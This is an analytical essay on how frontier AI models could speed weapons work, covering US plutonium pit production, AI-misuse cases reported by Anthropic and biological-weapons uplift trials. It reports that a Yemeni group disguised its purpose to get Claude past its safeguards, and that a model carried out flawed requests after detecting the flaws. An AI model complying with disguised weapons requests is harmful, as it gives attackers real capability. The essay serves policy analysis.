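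The greatest limit on new American warheads is probably the supply of plutonium pits, the hollow cores that start the nuclear explosion. The United States stopped making them in quantity in 1989, when it halted production at the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado. It now plans to make 80 a year, 30 at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant at Savannah River in South Carolina. GAO said the plan was probably NNSA's largest ever investment in weapons production.

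Congress required at least 10 pits in fiscal year 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026, according to The Washington Times (2025). An NNSA spokesman would not tell the newspaper whether the agency had met the requirement, because the number is classified. Other public statements suggest that it had not. In April 2026, halfway through the fiscal year in which Los Alamos was supposed to make 30 pits, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told Congress that production there had "just begun" (Salem 2026, in *EnergySec*). Wright's goals are 100 pits during the present administration and 80 a year by 2030. The Savannah River plant is not due for completion until September 2035, at a cost of over 22 billion dollars, according to Arms Control Today's *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*. Los Alamos would therefore have to make all 80 pits a year itself to meet the 2030 goal, nearly three times its share under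 the existing plan.

The causes of delay are mostly physical. Los Alamos has been held up partly by trouble obtaining gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which technicians handle plutonium. GAO's *Assessments of NNSA Major Projects* (2026) found that total cost overruns on NNSA's large construction projects had grown from 2.1 billion dollars in 2023 to 4.8 billion by June 2025, and total delays from 9 years to 30. A new uranium plant in Tennessee is six years late. These problems show how much of the work is done away from a computer. Most of them arose before o3 was running on the classified network, so they are not evidence that AI failed to help.

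Some of the missing work is paperwork, which a model should be good at. GAO asked in 2020 for a single master schedule covering all plutonium production, and NNSA still had not produced one by December 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026). NNSA probably had enough staff to write the schedule, but a schedule of this kind also requires many offices and contractors to commit to dates, which a model cannot do for them.

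The W87-1 shows how these limits affect a particular warhead. It is meant for the Sentinel, the next American land-based missile, and uses newly made pits. NNSA restarted the programme in 2019, and its published plans put the first complete warhead in the early 2030s. The estimates below assume that the date is 2031, about five years from now, and that a model makes some share of the remaining work seven times faster. That speed-up is NNSA's own figure for Aires Tide and is probably too generous for a warhead. If the share is 20 per cent, Amdahl's law gives a remaining time of 5 × (0.8 + 0.2/7), or 4.1 years, which saves about ten months. If it is 50 per cent, the remaining time is 2.9 years, which saves a little over two years. Nobody outside the programme knows the true share. The lower one seems more plausible, because Los Alamos completed the first production-quality pit for this warhead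 in 2024, so much of the basic design must be settled.

Saving ten months or two years on design would bring forward the first warhead, but the date of the last could still depend on how fast Los Alamos makes pits. Suppose, for illustration, that the Air Force wants 300 warheads and that Los Alamos makes 30 pits a year from the start of 2027, all for the W87-1. The last pit would then arrive at the end of 2036, however early the engineers finished. Making 40 pits a year instead would bring that date forward by two and a half years, more than the optimistic case for faster design. A model might also help with production, for instance by helping to find out why some castings fail inspection. This could be more valuable than any help with design, but there are no published results on it.

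Research on ageing could also relieve the shortage by showing that the country needs fewer new pits. In 2006 JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, concluded that most types of pit would last at least a century. In 2019 it was more cautious and recommended restarting production as soon as possible. If an AI model helped the laboratories determine how long pits last, they might avoid years of production. But Congress has required production at both sites, and a finding that old pits are sound would not by itself change the law.

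### Certification without nuclear tests

Before a new warhead enters the stockpile, the laboratories must certify that it will work, and since 1992 they have done so without nuclear tests. In October 2025 President Trump announced on social media that he had ordered nuclear weapons testing to resume, but Wright said a few days later that the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions. The United States had still not resumed explosive testing when Vox published its account in April 2026.

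The laboratories argue that AI can shorten both design and certification. More simulations and flight tests give designers more evidence, and AI models can help prepare these simulations and tests, compare the results with old test records and look for anomalies that a tired analyst would miss. Bob Webster, deputy director of weapons at Los Alamos, told Vox that the laboratory now does calculations he "could only dream of doing" when he began work on nuclear testing in the 1980s. Williams accepts that there is no "silver bullet" and that thermonuclear warheads take years to develop, but he thinks AI and 3D printing can bring the laboratories much closer to fielding new weapons quickly.

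This case is strongest for small changes to warheads that the United States has already tested, because simulations become less reliable the further a design departs from past tests. A model that can produce thousands of novel designs is therefore least useful for the designs that differ most from those tested. Engineers could test Aires Tide by dropping it from a balloon, but they have no equivalent test for the nuclear part of a warhead. If nuclear testing resumed, novel designs would be easier to check, and a model that proposed them would be more useful.

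Certification also depends on people's judgement, and AI may make that judgement harder to acquire. Young scientists at Los Alamos have traditionally learned their craft by doing senior scientists' routine work, which models are now taking over. Earl Lawrence, chief scientist of the laboratory's AI office, told Vox that "we need to be intentional about how we train the next generation". The designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed thought full training might take ten years. A laboratory that hands routine work to models now might not notice a shortage of experienced people until the mid-2030s, when it needs them to judge whether a model's answer is right.

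### What a new warhead would add to deterrence

Williams also writes that the United States is in a "capabilities race" with Russia and China, and that the ability to field made-to-order nuclear weapons quickly would discourage both from seeking an advantage with novel weapons of their own. On this view, the ability would deter rivals even if the United States never built the weapons, because they would expect the United States to respond promptly to any new capability.

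Critics of new warheads reply that the United States already has roughly 3,700 warheads, which Russia and China fear because enough would survive an attack and reach their targets. The political scientist Robert Jervis made the classic version of this argument in the 1980s, when he wrote that once each side can destroy the other even after being struck first, further refinements to either arsenal change very little. A warhead that is 5 per cent lighter, or ready in 2030 instead of 2031, would leave a Russian or Chinese leader with the same reasons for caution. The argument applies even more strongly to improvements in safety and cost, which are worth having but no adversary would notice.

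The usual answer is that large weapons may not deter small attacks. If Russia used one low-yield weapon on a battlefield, its leaders might doubt that an American president would reply with a much larger one. A smaller, more precise warhead would make the threat of retaliation more believable, which is presumably why Williams asks for "prompt, precise, and proportional" weapons. The argument is serious, but it concerns which weapons a country has, and AI matters to it only if slow design is what prevents a country from getting the weapons it needs.

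Recent experience suggests that the laboratories often don't need frontier models to produce a new warhead quickly. In February 2018 the Pentagon's review of nuclear policy called for a low-yield warhead for submarine missiles. NNSA modified an existing warhead, the W76, and the Navy had the new version at sea by about the end of 2019, before frontier models could have contributed anything. The laboratories were quick because they changed a tested design as little as possible. A weapon not based on a tested design would take far longer. A model might save years of design work on such a weapon, but the weapon would also be the hardest kind to certify and might have to wait for new pits.

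## Six attempts to build or equip weapons with a commercial model

The American laboratories release little about how their scientists use AI models, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can see what its customers ask for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) draws on such records to describe six attempts to use Claude to make or equip conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The report covers activity that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and also deals with hacking, biology, surveillance and fraud. In four of the weapons cases, the users wanted software or designs for a weapon. The other two concerned buying equipment and gathering intelligence.

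The six cases are not a representative sample. Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases, and only from users it had caught. Researchers at a Russian or Chinese weapons institute whose computers have no internet connection could not have used Claude for their secret work, so they would not be among those users. The evidence therefore comes mostly from contractors, freelancers and research staff at the edges of established programmes. The users in these cases had Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Mythos models.

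### The missile cell in northern Yemen

Anthropic found a weapons engineering group in northern Yemen with three projects: a guided rocket, a multi-stage ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles called R2000. One version of the R2000 was a hypersonic glide vehicle, which manoeuvres towards its target at more than five times the speed of sound. Anthropic did not name the group, but JNS's *Anthropic reveals Yemenis vibecoding ballistic missile guidance* inferred from the description of the long-range missile that the group probably belonged to the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of the north. This seems likely, since few others could fire rockets there undisturbed, but Anthropic has not confirmed it.

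The group used Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs software on the user's computer, in place of human software engineers. Its members ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. They were developing guidance and control software, which keeps a rocket stable and steers it. According to Outlook India's *How A Yemen-Based Houthi Weapons Cell Used Claude To Develop Missile Software*, the group also simulated missile flights so it would need fewer real ones. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the group disguised its purpose and got answers to others.

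The group then fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. A rocket can fail because of its motor, structure, wiring or software, so we cannot tell from the failure whether Claude's code was any good. The quick return to Claude is more informative, because it shows how a group that can fire a rocket and observe what happens can give a model test results that a group without one would not have. Claude substituted for engineers, but it was more useful because the group had its own equipment.

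The value of Claude's help also depends on what the group could have obtained elsewhere. If its members were Houthis, the obvious alternative was Iranian help. The Houthis have already attacked Israel with ballistic missiles, as JNS notes. Tel Aviv is about 1,900 km from Saada, a city in the Houthi heartland, so a missile with a range of a little over 2,000 km would hardly extend their reach. But the Houthis' long-range missiles are largely of Iranian design, and *Anthropic finds Claude AI-assisted missile development activity in Yemen*, published by Mint, described a continuing war involving Iran that was disrupting energy supplies and trade in the region. A home-made missile might make the Houthis less dependent on Iran during such a war, even if it could reach no new targets. That could have strategic value, though nobody has shown that they achieved it.

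Akash Shah's *AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier* (2026), published by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, calls this the first publicly documented case on such a scale. Shah writes that a non-state group replaced an engineering team with a commercial AI agent to improve the range and precision of ballistic missiles. There is good evidence that Claude took the place of engineers, but no evidence that any missile became more precise or flew further.

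The security expert Bruce Schneier expects more such cases, because AI spreads expertise. His *Using AI for Weapons Development* (2026) drew attention to the rocket, and one of his readers, Clive Robinson, objected that steering such a vehicle with phone-type hardware, as the Yemeni group tried to do, was a second-year undergraduate project. He wrote that people could do it without AI because the software is freely available. Robinson may well be right about the rocket. If so, Claude saved the group from having to find a few competent programmers, which may not be easy in northern Yemen, but did not give it a rare skill. A multi-stage missile or a glide vehicle is far harder to build, and Anthropic reports no test of either, so the group's only known physical progress was on its easiest weapon.

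Anthropic banned the accounts and shared what it knew with governments and companies. By then the group had built simulation tools that work offline without Claude, so it can presumably continue, though more slowly.

### Two Chinese projects

One user in China was trying to sell the Chinese navy a system for intercepting torpedoes. They used Claude to help write a proposal of more than 200 pages, a slide deck for executives, and a specification for the fire control system, which aims the interceptor and times its response. Claude also wrote parts of the software and a plan for testing it, and used public sources to compare the system with American ones. After each draft of the proposal, the user told Claude to act as a hostile expert reviewer, then revised the text to answer the criticism.

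The user claimed to be an equipment manufacturer in the American defence sector. Anthropic thinks the user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer but could not attribute the work to any specific organisation. Some newspapers were less careful. Hindustan Times, for example, attributed the work of one unidentified user to the Chinese state in its headline, *Anthropic says it caught China using Claude to develop an anti-torpedo weapon*.

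The project got as far as a document that still needed a manufacturer's approval, with certification and operational testing to follow. Anthropic says that Claude shortened the work on compliance papers, fire control logic and reviews, but it doesn't compare this with how long people would have taken. If such a proposal takes six months without a model and two with one, which is a generous assumption, the model saves about 3 per cent of a ten-year programme. The saving would matter more to a company that could now bid for three contracts instead of one. But a fluent document can also help a weak design pass review, and the navy would then lose the saved time later.

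The other Chinese project would be useful only to a state with an air force. Its developer built a suite of about 16 software modules for electronic warfare, the use of radio and radar signals to detect, jam or deceive an opponent. The software estimated what an opponent's radars and missile batteries could cover, ranked them as targets, and assigned jamming flights to them over a campaign of several days. Partway through 12 versions, the developer changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, major air bases and Patriot missile batteries. Anthropic assesses that the developer was a defence researcher with links to Chinese research institutions, including the armed forces' Academy of Military Sciences.

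Of the six cases, this one best supports the view that a model complements existing capacity. China already has the jammers, aircraft and missiles that such a campaign would need, and planning software needs no manufacturing, so it is finished once it runs reliably. A group without an air force could not use it. But the Chinese armed forces presumably already have planning software, along with secret measurements of Taiwan's radars that a researcher would be unwise to enter into an American chatbot. Without good measurements, the program's estimates of jamming could be badly wrong. The Taiwan scenario also doesn't prove that anyone was preparing an attack, because any Chinese researcher in this field would choose Taiwan as an example. There is no public evidence that a military unit adopted the software.

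The researcher also ran another model on an internal network and connected the software to it. They may have used Claude because it wrote better code or because it was convenient. The finished program did not depend on Claude, so the researcher could keep using it after their accounts were banned.

### A Russian drone swarm

In mid-May 2026 a small team in Russia began using Claude Code to write software for a swarm of explosive first-person-view drones. A pilot normally steers these cheap drones by watching video from an onboard camera. The team wanted the drones to coordinate with one another, recognise targets and attack without a pilot. Its design let the software select a person as a target and detonate the drone without a human decision. The team trained the recognition software on footage of combat in Ukraine, and its demonstrations repeatedly used a strike point in the Donetsk region.

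Anthropic judges that the team were freelancers who did civilian and military work and were not part of the Russian state. It found nine accounts, eight of which the team used only for ordinary jobs. The team had ties to a regional university with a research centre associated with the Russian Academy of Sciences. Its members claimed funding from the Defence Ministry and two state technology funds, but Anthropic could not verify this.

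The team tested its software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. This took at most about three and a half months, since the report covers activity that Anthropic had stopped by August. That is quick for a few people working on nearly every part of the system at once. But Anthropic does not report that a drone ever flew with the software, let alone a swarm. Code that works on a desk still has to work despite vibration, bad weather and enemy jamming, and a swarm must also keep many drones in contact.

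GNET groups this team with the Yemeni cell and sees a possible pattern of unconnected non-state groups using AI to make up for a shortage of specialists. Two cases that a company picked for their novelty are weak evidence of a trend, and the Russian team probably doesn't belong in the same category. If its claim about Defence Ministry money is true, it was supplying one of the largest drone programmes in the world, however informally. Russia would then benefit because a handful of freelancers can attempt work that used to require an established company. This would give Russia more designs, but it would still have to choose among them, test them and manufacture the one it chose.

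### Buying parts and studying a rival's weapons

The user in the second Russian case described themselves as a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. They used Claude to find suppliers, draft price requests, write tender documents and compare offers. The goods included German-made instruments for measuring magnetic fields, several thousand space-grade solar wafers, and oxygen systems for aircrew. They were also arranging encryption equipment and the construction of a hospital for a National Guard unit. The user hid the real customer in many of the inquiries, but stated in briefings to their director that the aim was to evade European trade controls.

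Anthropic linked some of the orders to Russian government and defence customers but could not confirm the rest. The user described one order as already shipped, so at least some of the trade was probably real. The model did clerical work, collecting prices and links for about 40 items per tender, which a person could have done with more time.

This case still matters to the argument that a model cannot supply materials. A model cannot make a magnetometer, but it can help an official contact more of the firms that sell them. A Russian laboratory that lacks one German instrument might gain more from an extra supplier than from finishing its design work a month sooner. The gain is limited because the supplier must have the goods and be willing to send them, and governments can close the route once they find it. Anthropic says such work is particularly hard to detect because each request looks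 like ordinary business on its own.

A user in China did similar desk work on foreign directed-energy weapons, which damage targets with beams of energy such as microwaves. The user claimed to edit an internal defence publication and lead a team of three. Over dozens of sessions, they used Claude to search public sources and draft briefings for senior party, military or security officials. They wanted to identify the device that generated the microwaves in one weapon, and the company that supplied the device, so that China could copy the weapon or develop countermeasures. The American microwave weapon that interested them most had become public only days earlier.

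The user's output included a 23-page report and briefings, some with about 45 pages of appendices. Anthropic concluded from the range of sources and the methods of analysis that the user worked to the standard of a state intelligence service. It did not establish which organisation employed them, and there is no sign that they identified the device correctly or that anyone built a countermeasure. If a three-person team can now do as much analysis as ten people, China gets earlier warning of more foreign weapons. Its engineers would still have to build equipment in response, which usually takes years.

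### Did the users already have the hardware and the skill?

Anthropic states that the people in the four development cases wrote software for hardware they already understood and could access. If so, the model mostly helped people who had some capacity to begin with, and the cases are not evidence that it can turn a complete novice into a weapons maker. The details support Anthropic's statement much more strongly in some cases than in others.

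The group in Yemen certainly had a rocket and somewhere to fire it. But its members used Claude in place of software engineers and had to ask it why their test failed, so there were gaps in their understanding. Anthropic reports no hardware for the glide vehicle. The Russian freelancers had circuit boards and small computers, which anyone can buy, and it isn't clear that they had a fleet of drones. The evidence that the anti-torpedo designer had access to naval equipment is mainly Anthropic's judgement about who the designer worked with. The electronic-warfare researcher had links to a military academy but may never have touched the relevant hardware, which belonged to the Chinese armed forces.

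The users had hardware, or were close to an organisation that had it, but were short of programmers or time. This is partly consistent with both claims about existing capacity. The model replaced scarce labour, as the substitute claim predicts, and that labour was valuable because there was a rocket to steer or an air force to direct. The Yemeni group probably made the largest proportional gain, since it seems to have had the fewest software engineers. The Chinese anti-torpedo designer probably had colleagues who could have written the same proposal, so the model mostly saved time.

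As far as Anthropic could see, Claude did not solve a materials or manufacturing problem in any of the six cases, and nobody used it to make a better rocket motor or get a factory working. Writing about its own drone and targeting tests, Anthropic similarly says that access to materials and manufacturing equipment will remain an important constraint for now, and it calls for research into whether models can help overcome it.

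A state can put a product into use much sooner when there is nothing to manufacture. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a case from the same threat report in which one consultant, who according to Anthropic was working with Mali's intelligence service, used Claude to build a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. The system went into operation, and the ban on the consultant's account did not affect it because it ran on local models. In China, an intelligence unit concerned with religion shrank from many teams of analysts to one office, which produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. Both cases had larger practical results than any of the weapons cases. In both, labour was the limiting factor, and the state already had the telephone networks or the files.

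Using a foreign company's model may save time, but it also risks exposing secrets. Each of these users described their work to Anthropic, an American company that says it shares intelligence with the authorities where appropriate. Officials in Washington may now know which American microwave weapon a Chinese analyst found most interesting, and what that analyst had failed to work out. A small group with no engineers might accept this risk, but an established programme has more secrets to lose and less need of the help, so it has a good reason to prefer a weaker model on its own computers.

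### The simulated drone tests

Anthropic also published its tests of simulated drones and of locating people on the day of the threat report. In the guidance test, a model's software had to fly the drone into a vehicle several hundred metres away, and the model could revise the software after each launch. Each model made five attempts at each of nine difficulty levels, with 12 launches per attempt, for a total of 540 launches. In the payload test, the drone had to release a dummy load over a target, and a flight counted as accurate if the typical miss was five metres or less.

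The table gives the success rates of four Claude models and Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, in per cent.

| Model | Guidance: parked, easily visible vehicle | Guidance: vehicle at road speed | Guidance: all 540 launches | Payload: still target | Payload: slowly moving target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80 | 47 | 20 | nearly 100 | 76 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70 | 20 | 13 | 92 | 77 |
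| Claude Mythos 5 | 53 | 17 | 10 | nearly 100 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 83 | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.7 | 92 | under 50 |

Opus 5, the best model, did well on the easiest task but poorly in conditions resembling a battlefield. It hit the vehicle in about 108 of 540 launches, and about 48 of those hits came when the vehicle was parked and easy to see. When the vehicle's colour blended into the background, Opus 5 hit it 8 per cent of the time and the other models never did. No model could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, evading or surrounded by decoys. In the hardest payload test, with a weaving target and gusty wind, Opus 5 succeeded on 28 per cent of flights and no other model exceeded 7 per cent.

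Interference with satellite navigation, which is common in the war in Ukraine, caused similar problems. With a clean signal, every model except Sonnet 5 could fly the drone to its destination. When the signal dropped out, Opus 5 got within five metres of the destination on about a third of flights, while the two Mythos models typically ended a little under 30 metres away. Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 ended more than 100 metres away. All the models did badly when a false signal changed gradually, and none succeeded at the hardest level.

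Small differences between the models should not be given much weight. The launches within an attempt share most of their code, so each guidance figure for a single level depends on only five independent pieces of software. The gap between 80 and 70 per cent could therefore be luck, but the gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is too large and consistent to be explained that way. The results suggest that it matters a great deal which Claude model the actors in the six cases used. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 belong to families that both appear in the threat report, and one hit the vehicle nearly 30 times as often as the other.

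Anthropic regards the results as a minimum, because the models had no internet access and no human partner to spot their mistakes. That is reasonable for the software, since many of the weaker models' errors were of a kind that a competent person would notice. It is less convincing for a weapon, because the simulated scenery was much simpler than the real world. (In other ways the simulation was harder, since many real drones carry better cameras.)

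The drone tests also don't measure uplift, because no human engineers attempted the same tasks, alone or with a model's help. For a state, the comparison should also include what its armed forces already use. According to Anthropic, current Ukrainian drones can fly the last few hundred metres to a target automatically once the pilot has selected it. A state that makes or buys such drones already has software that works in a war, so a model that hits a parked car in a simulation adds little to its arsenal. The model might help the state's engineers rewrite the software more quickly when the enemy changes its jamming, but nobody has tested this.

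### Finding people

The intelligence tests do include some comparisons with people. Both Mythos models beat the champion players of the geography game at locating photographs. Opus 5 had a median error of 181 km, which put it about level with players in the next division down, who were off by 174 km. The comparison is rough, partly because the players could look around in their scenes.

The median is also a poor guide to military usefulness, because an intelligence service gains far more from locating someone to within 1 km than to within 40 km. Mythos Preview placed 23.7 per cent of the photographs within 1 km, Opus 5 placed 18 per cent and Kimi K3 placed 16.7 per cent. Although Kimi K3's median error was ten times that of Mythos Preview, it was about 70 per cent as likely to place a photograph within 1 km. A state that had to rely on Kimi K3, the open-weight model, would therefore be at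 less of a disadvantage than the medians suggest.

Other tests gave similar results. When Anthropic asked models to match accounts on different social networks that belonged to the same person, Kimi K3 did about as well as the best Claude models on the easy and medium cases, and fell behind only when people had hidden the connection more carefully. In the test that used a week of someone's posts to locate their home, another Chinese open-weight model, GLM 5.2, had a median error of 31.0 km, almost the same as Sonnet 5's 31.3 km. For 135 of the 1,697 people in that test (8 per cent), at least one model's guess was within a kilometre of their home. Most of the 135 had revealed their location by naming a street, a venue or a university building.

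Mythos Preview took 11 minutes to assess a file that would take a person an estimated two and a half hours to read. This nearly 14-fold difference is an unreliable measure of the model's speed advantage over an analyst, because it compares a complete assessment with reading time alone. An experienced analyst might also skim most of the file and still find what matters. The company admits that the invented posts in the files were repetitive and not very natural.

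These tasks favour established states more clearly than the drone tests do. A large intelligence service has more unread files than a small group and can also check the model's answers. Mythos Preview was off by more than a kilometre on three-quarters of the photographs. A service with other sources can discard the wrong locations, but a small group with only public posts would often be unable to tell which ones were wrong.

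### The company's interests and the response from China

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, writing about its own product and comparing it with a Chinese competitor's. The threat report does Anthropic some harm by showing that weapons developers got useful work out of Claude despite the safeguards. But it also makes Claude look powerful and Anthropic look vigilant, and it comes with an announcement of new filters to block weapons work. In its account of the tests, Anthropic also argues that democracies should protect their advantage in chips and chipmaking equipment.

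Two days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the same case in an essay. According to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026), he warned of grave danger if China took the lead in AI and asked the United States to keep its restrictions on chip sales. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry called this fearmongering, and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a veiled attempt to contain China. Neither addressed the three Chinese weapons cases. Chinese commentators had questioned the company's motives months before. Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* found several who argued that American AI companies promote stories about national security to show their own strategic importance.

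A motive to exaggerate does not make the cases false. Someone inventing them to sell a policy would probably have left out the failed rocket test and the admission that nobody could say who was behind the anti-torpedo proposal. The link to chip controls is much weaker. All six users reached Claude over the internet and needed no advanced chips of their own, so stricter limits on chip sales would not have stopped them. Such limits could affect models that a state runs itself, like the one on the electronic-warfare researcher's internal network, but Anthropic did not test that model.

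Outsiders cannot yet check most of what the company reports, because only the company has the records of the conversations. Anthropic notes that in the past, governments and United Nations panels usually discovered this kind of weapons work by examining captured hardware and public sources. If investigators recovered a guided rocket in Yemen, they could examine its software and find out how much of it was new and whether it worked. That would be much better evidence of the model's contribution than a record of the group's requests.

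## Biological weapons: what a model adds for a state with trained scientists

Pathogens are far easier to obtain than plutonium, and most of the equipment for a biological weapon has ordinary medical or industrial uses. Lack of skill therefore limits a biological programme more than it limits work on missiles or warheads, so a frontier model might help more here. How much it helps depends on which skills are scarce in a state that already employs trained biologists.

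### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had the largest biological weapons programme in history. After signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons, it secretly expanded the programme. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, employed thousands of researchers. The whole programme, including the army's institutes and the factories, is estimated to have employed tens of thousands of people.

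Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that biological weapons programmes rarely achieve the expected results, however much a state invests. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, debated the book with her and agree that the Soviet programme produced weapons. Its factories made hundreds of tons of one disease agent and scores of tons of others, and its engineers designed several kinds of bomb and tested them in the open air. But the programme achieved less than its resources would suggest. It started 20 years before the American programme, yet by the 1960s the two had achieved about the same. In its last two decades, it failed to produce a weapon from any genetically engineered agent, even though the state greatly enlarged it.

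This is partly because microorganisms are less predictable than nuclear materials. They evolve, and small differences in handling affect them. A working process therefore depends heavily on the tacit knowledge of particular people in a particular place, and both superpowers had long delays and repeated failures when they moved production between sites. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a production plant in Kazakhstan, also concludes that money, recipes and equipment are not enough to make a militarily useful weapon.

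Organisational problems explain the rest. Stalin's scientific protégé, Trofim Lysenko, had many competent biologists removed. Later, the KGB and the Communist Party had representatives in every facility and interfered in scientific questions. Institutes were far apart and competed with one another, and some staff faked results. Secrecy made the work more expensive and the science worse, because discoveries at one institute often did not reach the others. In her earlier article, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found the same constraints in smaller programmes such as South Africa's.

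One of the reviewers, Jacques Hymans, asked how the Soviet programme had accomplished anything when it was so badly run. He suggested that its size and fragmentation might have helped by sheltering scientists from Moscow. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that Soviet scientists were far from autonomous, and that freedom did not guarantee success. South Africa's programme was completely free from political control, and its director used that freedom to enrich himself. She credits the Soviet achievements to earlier research and to a few directors and politicians who worked around the system.

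Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, objected that if the whole Soviet system was dysfunctional, its failure to engineer new weapons is a poor test of whether anyone could. This seems right. The Soviet record shows that trained staff and large budgets are not enough, but a well-run programme with modern equipment might do much better, with or without AI.

A model could relieve some of the Soviet programme's problems by giving isolated teams advice they would otherwise have needed from another institute, and by preserving some of what retiring scientists had written down. But it cannot make staff report their results honestly, and a model trained on faked results would reproduce them. The Soviet government also chose to keep its institutes ignorant of one another's work, and a government with that policy is unlikely to give them a shared model trained on all their research.

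Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches at George Mason University, doubts that AI removes the barrier, because new tools require new kinds of expertise to solve the problems they create (George Mason University, 2024). She said this before any of the models discussed below existed.

### A trial with novices

The largest public experiment on whether models help people in a biology laboratory tested beginners. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used was harmless. Half the participants, chosen at random, had only the internet, while the rest also had the leading models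 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters switched off.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). So few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a fairly large effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models reduced the chance of success, to 2.62. People with models tended to get further, and a larger share of them had succeeded at 21 of the 22 recorded stages. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows a manual skill better than text does.

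A state's trained biologists can already keep cells alive and follow a procedure, so the trial measured help with a problem that the state solved long ago. Experts might gain less than novices because they already know most of what they could learn from a model, or they might gain more because they can recognise its mistakes. In the trial, models frequently suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials. People with models placed their first orders sooner than the others but were no more likely to order the right things. A trained scientist would have caught many of these errors and still saved time.

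The trial gives only a hint about which is more likely. On the one task where enough people succeeded for a comparison, the researchers found no clear sign that earlier experience in biology changed the benefit of having a model. But hardly any of the participants had much experience, so this is weak evidence about professionals.

### Experts with a frontier model

Better evidence on how much models help experts comes from the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's June 2026 report on the new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's staff and outside specialists mostly tested an early version without the usual safeguards. They did not try any of the model's biological designs in a laboratory, so the results concern plans and analysis.

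In one test, six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models. The teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, including two of the world's leading experts, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalists' teams did better than all three specialists' teams. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI.

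Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. If so, it supports the view that a model substitutes for expertise, even at a very high level. But no team worked without the model, so we don't know whether the specialists would have won without it. Six teams are also too few to show whether the two groups were equal or the specialists kept a modest advantage. The 40 to 95 days are the graders' estimate, and nobody timed a team doing the same work without the model.

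The only expert trial with a control group was in chemistry. Seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. None were weapons experts. Anthropic reports that the model gave its users significant uplift and seemed to make up for expertise they lacked. The company also found that the model could do more for users with more expertise, both in science and in using models, as one would expect if the model complements expertise.

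Specialists in biological defence also described the model as a force multiplier for expert research, and several said it did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. But its plans remained superficial until an expert refined them, and some of its errors would have been catastrophic if nobody had caught them. It often carried out a flawed request even after detecting the flaw.

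In another trial, five teams planned a catastrophic biological attack with the model's help. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but the least on acquiring and producing the agent, and every plan had critical gaps. A state's advantage over a small group is greatest in production, where it has the laboratories and staff. On this evidence, a model would do little to reduce that advantage.

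Mythos 5 was strongest on well-defined computer tasks. In one, it had to analyse measurements of genetic sequences and then design better sequences. Since 2018, 57 leading specialists in the United States have attempted the same task. The model's average score beat at least three-quarters of them, and one of its eight attempts produced a better design than any of theirs. A state with a large biotechnology industry already employs such people, so the model would mainly let it attempt many more designs, which would then require more laboratory time to test.

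### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. A well-funded team with such a model could do everything from design to use without recruiting a world-leading specialist.

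In June Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 and judged that it fell short of CB-2, though much less clearly than earlier models. The main reasons were that the model rarely produced genuinely new ideas and showed poor strategic judgement. Yet the company said that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced actors, and could probably speed up expert teams developing novel biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success.

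These statements are consistent, because CB-2 is about whether a model can replace a scarce expert. A team that already has such an expert may work much faster with a model that cannot replace one. A model below CB-2 could therefore still be very useful to an established programme, which makes CB-2 a poor guide to a model's value to such a programme.

The threshold used to be broader, covering any model that could "significantly help" threat actors with novel weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Judging by Anthropic's description, Mythos 5 would probably have crossed it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi considers replacing scarce experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about focusing only on that one.

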